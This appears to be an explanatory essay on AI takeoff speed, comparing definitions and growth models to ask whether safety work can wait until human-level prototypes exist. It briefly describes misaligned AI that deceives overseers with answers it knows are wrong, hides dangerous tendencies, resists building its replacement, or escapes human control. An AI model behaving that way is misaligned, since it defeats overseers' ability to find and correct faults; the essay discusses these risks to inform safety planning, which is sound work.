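# AI takeoff speed and when safety work should begin

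## What is being asked, and why does speed matter for safety work?

AI takeoff is the transition of artificial intelligence from one specified level of capability to a higher one, usually from about human level to far beyond it. Published guesses about how long it would take range from days to decades.

The two questions are how long AI would take to pass from human level to superintelligence, and whether most safety work can wait until systems are near human level. The answer to the first affects the second. If takeoff is slow, researchers may have years to study human-level systems and to find and fix their faults before anyone builds something much more capable. If takeoff is fast, they will have to do most of that learning beforehand, through theory and work on weaker systems. A long takeoff would not by itself justify waiting, because extra years help only if people can see the faults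 and correct them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks a human can, though definitions vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) plans for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such differences can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

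Superintelligence is a higher bar. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. An AI is misaligned if it gives confident answers that satisfy its human overseers even though it has learned that the answers are wrong. (They use "know" and "learn" loosely and make no claim about consciousness.) Ordinary testing should catch most faults like the burnt-out line, but the false answers are harder to catch because they pass the check that people would use to find them.

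### Good's argument

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

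That proviso contains much of the alignment problem. A machine's advice on how to control it is worth having only if the machine is already docile, so somebody has to solve at least part of the problem before asking for that advice.

Researchers now call the loop in Good's argument recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems. The term covers both systems that design their successors and systems that alter themselves. Good (1962) saw that this difference might matter, because a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

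Good started his loop with a machine far above human level, but present-day versions start with less capable systems. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that, as AI systems automate research and development, they will produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, which will then automate more of the research. No single system in that loop has to be exceptionally capable, because a large number of competent ones running fast might be enough.

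Good's argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve. Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total stays under 24 months however many follow. Suppose instead that every round takes twelve months, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the researchers' greater ability only just offsets the difficulty. Ten rounds then take ten years. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, and with a third in which each round brings a smaller gain than the last until progress stops. To conclude that takeoff will be short, one also needs evidence about how long each round takes and how much it adds.

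### Training, checkpoints and correction

The second question, whether safety work can wait, depends on how developers correct an AI system, which depends on how they make one. A present-day model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To set the parameters, training software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with a vast body of text, then train the model on examples of good behaviour and on scores for its answers and actions.

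The software periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was when the copy was saved. Developers test models at several stages. OpenAI states in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment. When a test reveals a fault, developers can train the model further to try to remove it. They can also reset the system, which means stopping it and either restoring an earlier checkpoint or retraining from one, perhaps with different data or a different scoring rule. A correction cycle is one round of finding a fault, diagnosing it, changing the system and testing it again.

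A reset restores only the model's parameters. It does not recall an email the model sent or delete a copy of the model on somebody else's server. Even so, engineers in most fields would envy this degree of control. The main reason for thinking that safety work can wait is the hope that developers will have the same control over early AGI prototypes.

### Why correction needs time

Trial and error works when people survive the errors and have time to learn from them. For an AI system, that time runs from the first fault developers can see to the first fault nobody can undo. If this window has length *W* and one correction cycle takes *c*, developers get about *W*/*c* attempts. With a three-month cycle, a two-year window allows eight attempts, while a two-month window closes before the first is finished.

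The numbers are invented, but the ratio helps show when a slow takeoff would be useful. A slower takeoff tends to lengthen *W*, but only if the faults are visible, because the window opens when someone notices a problem, not when the problem begins. A model that hid a dangerous tendency for five years and then acted on it would leave developers no window, however gradual its progress had been.

Developers might also shorten *c*. Shah and colleagues expect that an accelerating feedback loop would leave very little calendar time to notice and react to problems, so they suggest that AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work. If diagnosis and repair sped up as much as everything else, a short takeoff could contain as many correction cycles as a long one. That is a big assumption, because some steps, such as watching how a system behaves over months of real use, don't go faster when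 researchers think faster. Developers would also need good grounds to trust the AI systems doing the checking.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow development to study AI systems more carefully as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Such a slowdown would lengthen takeoff, so the speed of takeoff is partly a choice, although no single company makes it alone.

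The two firms lean different ways on how much can be left to trial and error. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed deploying less powerful versions of the technology and learning from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that holds generally, early work on weaker models is worth less than the same effort later, which is some reason to wait.

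Shah and colleagues start from harms that cannot be undone. Developers cannot wait until severe harm occurs before deciding how to prevent it, so they must prepare before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. The paper calls this an "evidence dilemma".

The two positions are closer than they look. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Both firms propose doing some safety work now and some later, but they disagree about which work can wait and for how long.

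### Speed, continuity and timelines

People who argue about AI takeoff often conflate its speed, timelines and continuity, which can vary separately. Speed is how long takeoff lasts once it has begun. Timelines concern when it begins. Continuity is whether capability passes through intermediate levels or skips them.

When AGI arrives is a separate question from how fast takeoff is. Suppose that in one future, developers build AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2043, a slow takeoff. In another, they build AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, a fast takeoff. Counting from 2026, the second future leaves more time before superintelligence (20 years rather than 17), but it includes only one year with an AGI to study, compared with 15 in the first. Someone who planned to put off safety work until AGI prototypes existed would do far better in the first future, even though AGI came sooner.

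Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument, quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He set out a two-by-two matrix, with AGI arriving soon or far off and takeoff slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon with a slow takeoff. He also claimed that an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely because it leaves less of a "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that a newly invented system could use at once. One commenter explained that if AGI were delayed by ten years, chips might improve so much that it could run on a small cluster of machines.

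Other commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that developers could still use much more computing power, so a very early AGI would arrive with a large overhang. Another asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money for chip manufacturing, as Altman was doing. These are forum comments, not research, but the objection about unused capacity is fair. An early start and a slow takeoff are separate claims, and Altman's link between them needs its own evidence.

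OpenAI writes that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems as more dangerous than they seemed, which OpenAI says is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

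Shah and colleagues also rely on continuity. They assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. A single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. If progress is roughly continuous, developers can test their methods as capabilities grow and discover which assumptions no longer hold. They can also plan for the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems until later.

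Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the assumption puts no limit on speed in calendar time. If AI systems take over the research, its inputs may grow very quickly, and capability can then rise steeply without skipping a level. Capability might also stand still for five years, jump in one training run, and stand still for another five. That takeoff would be slow in calendar time, but developers might learn little about the new system from tests run before the jump.

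Continuity therefore supports only half of the case for waiting. It gives developers reason to expect intermediate systems to practise on, but no indication of how long they would have with each one. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. If there were ten levels of capability between AGI and superintelligence, a developer who spent a year at each could run several correction cycles before moving on. A developer who spent a week at each would still pass through all ten levels, but might still be diagnosing the first fault at the end.

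## From what point to what point is takeoff measured?

The ten-level example above measured takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. Many published estimates use other start and end points, so two people who expect the same events in the same years can report takeoffs of very different lengths.

### From human level to superintelligence

The best-known measure, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the calendar time a human-level machine would take to become radically superintelligent. Katja Grace lists the stages in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book. A system first reaches human level, then "crossover", the point at which its own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Later the system alone becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and after that it reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom calls the takeoff slow if it lasts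 decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

The labels matter because what people could do during a takeoff depends on how long it lasts. Matthew Barnett explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of the terms, that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react, and let developers test gradually more powerful systems. A takeoff lasting a few hours would leave little time for either.

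Barnett also reports that some people object to using calendar time at all. They would prefer to count how much of the work of aligning AI gets done during takeoff, although that is harder to measure. This is a good objection, because a short takeoff with quick correction cycles can allow more attempts than a long one with slow cycles.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, divides takeoff into smaller steps and starts it before AI reaches human level in general. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, and its "research taste" (its skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) matches that of the best human researcher. A Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. An SAR could be excellent at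 machine learning but bad at reading X-rays, so it might arrive well before TED-AI. The group describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

The group's last step is superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier version of the forecast, measured such leads in doublings. If the best human researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a superintelligent researcher's work is worth sixteen times the best human researcher's (four doublings).

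That earlier version also used a different starting point, the "superhuman coder", which does the coding for AI research as well as the best human but much faster, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The SAR in that version had to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. Anyone comparing durations from the two versions has to check both the name of the milestone and its definition.

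### Tasks and world output

In his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson uses a much earlier starting point. He measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's job includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. The measure therefore depends on what AI could do in the economy, whether or not firms use it yet.

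Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low because a single success, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach it. He thought 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. (World output was about $100 trillion, about half of it went to workers, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.)

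Automation also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace. If AI matched people at every task in 2030 but chips remained scarce until 2032, takeoff by Davidson's definition would last until 2032. He treats the transition from AGI to superintelligence separately, because he thinks people disagree more about the earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge impact.

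In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that requires no judgement about AI's abilities. As Barnett quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The test doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts. Even a "slow" takeoff would involve rapid growth, since doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades. Barnett adds that output might never double in a single year, which he calls "no takeoff".

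Economic output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it can lag behind AI's abilities. Davidson considered measuring takeoff from when world output grows 5% a year to when it grows 30% a year, but he noted that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output or kept it small.

Tobias Baumann proposes tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises, a proposal Barnett also describes. This avoids having to pick the moment when AI becomes "human-level". There may be no such moment if AI passes people in some fields long before others. Baumann would also allow units other than calendar time, such as time adjusted for the rate of economic growth or social change.

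### Clocks that start at superintelligence

Some people measure takeoff from the arrival of superintelligence, because they mainly want to know how soon it would change the rest of the world. One possible endpoint is the loss of human control. The nearest established term is "foom", which Barnett traces to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a foom, a single system quickly becomes too competent for the rest of the world to control.

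Foom therefore claims both that takeoff will be fast and that one project will outstrip everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the second claim, but he also thought change could be fast. He argued that machine intelligence could make world output double within months.

Measuring takeoff to loss of control leaves the end point ambiguous, because AI may be able to take control before it does so. If the systems are aligned, they will never take over, so measuring to an actual takeover would give no end point. Davidson thinks AI that can replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, AI will have that ability before superintelligence, and a measurement that starts at superintelligence starts too late.

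Another possible endpoint is a transformed economy. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She would count how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in one calendar year once AI had automated all the intellectual work.

On what Cotra calls the classic fast view, self-improvement produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. That AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI improves itself quickly only once machines have also automated the physical production of chips and everything else AI depends on. People would see physical signs earlier, and the transformation would take years. Cotra suspects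 that most people who doubt the extreme risks from AI expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would speed up research only modestly or just prevent it from slowing down.

### One future on every clock

An invented future shows how far the measures can diverge. Its dates are not forecasts.

- In January 2028, AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- In January 2030, the first SAR is running.
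- In July 2030, AI reaches human level at all cognitive tasks, with enough copies to do everyone's work.
- In January 2031, developers have a superintelligent system.
- World output doubles from the start of 2029 to the start of 2033, and doubles again by the start of 2034.

To fill in the remaining clocks, suppose that the superhuman coder arrives in January 2029 and that world output doubles over the four years from 2029, growing by 8%, 13%, 20% and 37% in successive years. The economy counts as transformed here once output has doubled within a single year.

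| Measure | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human level | Strong superintelligence | 6 months, "moderate" |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Superintelligence | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 2 years |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 2.5 years |
| World growth rate | 5% a year | 30% a year | About 3 years |
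| Christiano | Four-year doubling of output | One-year doubling of output | "Slow" |
| Transformed economy | Superintelligence | First one-year doubling complete | 3 years |
| Loss of control | Superintelligence | People can no longer stop the system | 3 months if this happens in April 2031, no end if it never happens |

TED-AI would fall between July 2030 and January 2031, because matching the top experts is harder than matching ordinary professionals. The first row also treats Bostrom's strong superintelligence as equivalent to the AI Futures Project's superintelligence, although his bar is higher, since he requires AI to be vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. If AI needed another year to reach that level, takeoff by his definition would last 18 months.

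Christiano's definition gives the most surprising result, because it counts the takeoff as slow even though AI goes from human level to superintelligence in six months. Nobody could confirm this until the four-year doubling is complete at the start of 2033, two years after superintelligence arrives. World output is only about 22% higher when the superintelligent system first runs than at the start of 2029, so watching for a doubling would not have warned economists in time.

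### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Suppose a company in the same future announces in January 2028 that its system, which can do 20% of cognitive tasks, is AGI. Takeoff from AGI to superintelligence now lasts three years instead of six months, although every event happens on the same date. Cotra thinks something like this happens in real debates. She writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last.

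A higher bar for superintelligence has the same effect at the other end. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, combines a low start with a very high end. It defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence (ASI) reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it works at least about ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, people with better tools would keep raising the bar, and in the extreme case they could build a superintelligence and use it to win the comparison.

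A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, but didn't exceed them, would fall between those two levels, well above the median human and well below the ten-year research effort. Genewein and colleagues would call it a form of superintelligence too, though they draw no finer distinctions. TED-AI and the point where Davidson stops measuring takeoff also fall between the two levels. A takeoff "from AGI" might therefore begin either before or after expert-level systems exist, depending on the author.

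Genewein and colleagues don't need exact thresholds because they treat intelligence as continuous and want to describe routes from one region of that continuum to another. Measuring takeoff speed does require thresholds, and some of these routes make them hard to place. For example, individual systems might stay near human level while developers ran millions of fast copies and organised them like companies or research fields. The group might outperform any human organisation even though no single copy would be a genius. How well this would work, and on which problems, is an open question.

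Even the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks, as current systems already are. AI that improves unevenly may not reach human level at its weakest skill until it is far ahead in others. Takeoff measured from that point would be short partly because the measurement started so late. The end point is no easier to identify, since testing a system against thousands of experts over several years would be impractical. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might not readily recognise a superintelligence.

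They also doubt that the arrival of human-level AGI would transform society in a single step. If progress keeps accelerating, they think a series of transformations is more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

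That expectation leaves out an intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition fast. They also assume, to keep to their subject, that developers will solve alignment well enough, and they stress that this is a large assumption. So smooth progress in their sense is no evidence that the systems along the way would be safe, or that people could find their faults.

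### The time before the clock starts

The length of takeoff matters less for safety work than it seems to, because much of the useful time may come before takeoff begins. The pre-threshold period is the time from today to the first superintelligent system, including any years in which AGI prototypes exist. In the invented future, this period runs from October 2026 to January 2031, a little over four years, and Bostrom's measure covers only the last six months of it.

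In a variant of this scenario, AI stays below the 20% mark until June 2030, when a breakthrough takes it to human level within a month. Superintelligence still follows in January 2031. Takeoff by Bostrom's definition still lasts six months and the pre-threshold period is as long as before, but developers have seven months with systems above the 20% mark instead of three years. With a three-month correction cycle, they can complete two attempts instead of twelve.

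Delaying every event in the original future by ten years would also leave all the takeoff measures unchanged. A forecast of a six-month takeoff is compatible with all three futures, so no one can infer from it alone how much practice developers will get.

Davidson's measure captures more of the practice period, but it stops in July 2030, when the most dangerous stretch may be about to begin. A takeoff that is long by his measure could still be followed by a transition to superintelligence that takes a few weeks.

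Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that some challenges will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and that by default the world won't have time for slow trial and error.

Someone who wants to leave safety work until prototypes exist needs to know how much time there will be to correct faults, and none of these ways of timing takeoff measures that. In the hypothetical scenario, testers have three years if they notice that an AI able to do 20% of tasks already deceives them in the way a superintelligence would. They have only six months if the same fault first appears in AI that is at human level in everything.

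## What would make takeoff fast or slow?

Whether developers get three years or six months to correct such a fault depends on how fast research moves once AI systems do much of it. In Bostrom's model of that speed, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If optimisation power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, progress is twice as fast, but if both double, the rate doesn't change.

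Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise steeply after crossover, because each gain in the system's ability would then add to the effort behind the next one. Recalcitrance is harder to predict. It tends to rise as researchers use up the easy improvements, but it can fall when one good idea makes many new easy improvements possible.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this in 2008, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that using intelligence to increase intelligence would bring unusually high returns. People have built up knowledge, tools and institutions for thousands of years, but they could not change the basic design of their brains. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would be improving the same algorithms it uses to make improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to fizzle out or to go very fast, and thought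 anything in between was unlikely. He later pointed to human evolution as evidence. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and the benefits of a larger brain apparently kept outweighing the drawbacks.

Hanson doubted that intelligence works like this. He thought that a mind, like an economy, gets most of its ability from a large stock of separate skills, facts and tools, and that few innovations improve all of them at once. He also expected rival projects to buy or copy each other's improvements, so no project could keep the returns to itself.

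They disagreed about how much a gain in intelligence yields and who benefits. In a mathematical model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), when several research groups share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no group is self-amplifying alone. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if, as Hanson expected, no single project outstrips the rest.

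### The growth model

To go further, one has to put numbers on effort and difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the usual model from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is how fast technology improves. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

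The other two symbols, λ and β, are the important ones. λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. β (above zero) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore slows as A rises. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, since steady progress in them has required more and more research effort.

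AI changes the labour term. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's formula gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, δ × C^λ is just a number, k. Writing r for 1 + λ − β leaves

dA/dt = k × A^r

Better software now supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, while harder problems subtract β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the percentage growth rate rises on its own. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, the growth rate falls, although A keeps rising.

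Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | First doubling | From 500 to 1,000 | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.9 months | 2.6 years | 14.9 years | 74 years |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 10 weeks | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |

At r = 1.2 the curve becomes vertical after exactly five years, so going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain takes only a year. But the first doubling takes between seven and nine months in every row, so an observer with slightly noisy data could watch the whole doubling without learning which row matched the real world.

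Doubling k halves all the times in the table but does not change whether growth speeds up or slows down. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would be a short takeoff by most of the measures in the last section, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

Davidson and his co-authors often define r as the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but putting a published ratio of 1.5 into the table's formula would give the wrong result. The estimates below are ratios.

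The model also leaves out a major factor, improvement in the intelligence of each AI worker. A is efficiency, so an increase in A only adds more workers. Ord calls this growth in numbers a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

### What is r?

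The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research input. Anyone with good records of both could calculate it, but no such records exist.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried two ways round the problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. First, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r were above the threshold of 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was so large that the estimates as a whole ranged from below 1 to above it.

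Ho and Whitfill's second method used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, so they give computing two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. Software efficiency in the field grew about threefold a year. In logarithms, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and the combined inputs by about 1.15, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 0.96.

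An r of 0.96 is too close to 1 to be much help, and the true value could be higher or lower. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, the residual connections that language models use to pass information around a layer owe a lot to work on computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research it learned from. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. The output estimate is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant.

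The published estimates are also not independent tests. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and an earlier one by Daniel Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same set of estimates, from Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024.

Even if we knew r precisely for the past, it might not hold during takeoff. Economists built the Jones model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that it may fail badly when research labour grows by orders of magnitude. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With infinitely many brilliant researchers, it would predict infinite progress at once, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

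### Why generation time matters

Ord includes that waiting in the mathematics. In the equations above, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, the curve can never become vertical, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote appears only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit.

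The rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the opening section meet the first condition because their total never reaches 24 months, however many rounds follow. Suppose instead that each round takes twelve months divided by its number, which gives 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because they shrink too slowly to keep their total below any limit. The first hundred take a little over five years.

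In Ord's examples, generation time matters far more than the size of each gain. In one, the time per round of improvement shrinks slightly too slowly for capability to reach infinity in finite time, though capability still grows extremely fast. In another, the time shrinks slightly faster and capability reaches infinity in finite time, even though each round adds less than the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite, and he treats the asymptote as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. His result matters because growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose capability rises 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, and 10 percentage points more each month after that. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level, but the curve never becomes vertical. In the simple equation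 dA/dt = k × A^r, every curve that outpaces an exponential has an asymptote. Ord argues that once rounds take time, faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote becomes the normal case.

He thinks a takeoff might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, the growth rate climbs. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it levels off only when the systems approach some ceiling, which might be the best possible intelligence or the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do.

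### Training time

The first brake to consider is therefore the minimum length of a round of improvement. Ord lists loops that take anything from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds. A better way to train a model from scratch takes months to produce results, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If nothing else changed, the quick loops would soon run out of improvements, since a better scaffold can only do so much for the same model.

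But AI researchers can work on shortening training itself. A more efficient algorithm reaches the same ability with less computation, so the next model is ready sooner. Eth and Davidson considered this possibility but, like Ord, did not expect such improvements to continue for ever.

A minimum training time rules out an asymptote, but it may not slow takeoff much. If each round takes three months and doubles capability, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds, or two and a half years, which is faster than in the r = 1.2 row of the table. With one-month rounds, the same gain takes ten months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month correction cycle would finish repairing one system about when its third successor was ready, and would have to hope that the repair still worked on that successor.

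Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. These times seem a better warning sign than most, because a company knows how long its own training runs take, whereas estimating r requires an argument about the whole field.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need to test their ideas, which usually means training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for final training runs, with the rest used for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

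How much this would slow research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe substitution with a formula in which a number, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is negative, both inputs are essential, and adding more of just one eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

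The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to ρ. If both inputs have equal weight, it is 2 to the power of −1/ρ, which is 4 for ρ = −0.5, 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. No one has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how companies respond to the relative prices of labour and computing, with inconclusive results.

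Ho and Whitfill use a milder assumption, under which extra labour always helps, but less than proportionally. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the number of researchers alone raises total research effort by only 26%. That weighting cuts each of their estimates of r to a third of its original value, so the estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32 and all of them fall below 1.

People who expect a fast takeoff have a reasonable reply to the strictest versions of the argument that limited computing power would slow AI research. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI. If research needed both in fixed proportions, a shortage of one should have stopped progress long ago, and that hasn't happened. This reply is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than computing power in general.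 Those experiments get more expensive as the models grow, so researchers may never have had plenty of them.

The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this loop could accelerate AI progress alongside the software loop. It is slower, though, because it depends on manufacturing and construction, and other people can block it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

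Even the 30-fold limit would allow 30 years of software progress at the old rate in one year. Takeoff could therefore be very short even if a bottleneck prevented an explosion.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI makes nine-tenths of research work instantaneous but people do the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research goes only ten times faster. Any further speed-up has to come from the last tenth.

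John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thinks bottlenecks explain why AI had not produced explosive progress by September 2026. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he said that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user 100 times more productive, because research gets stuck wherever the model has poor judgement or cannot check its own work. Each new model fixes some of these weaknesses, but users discover others after a month or so.

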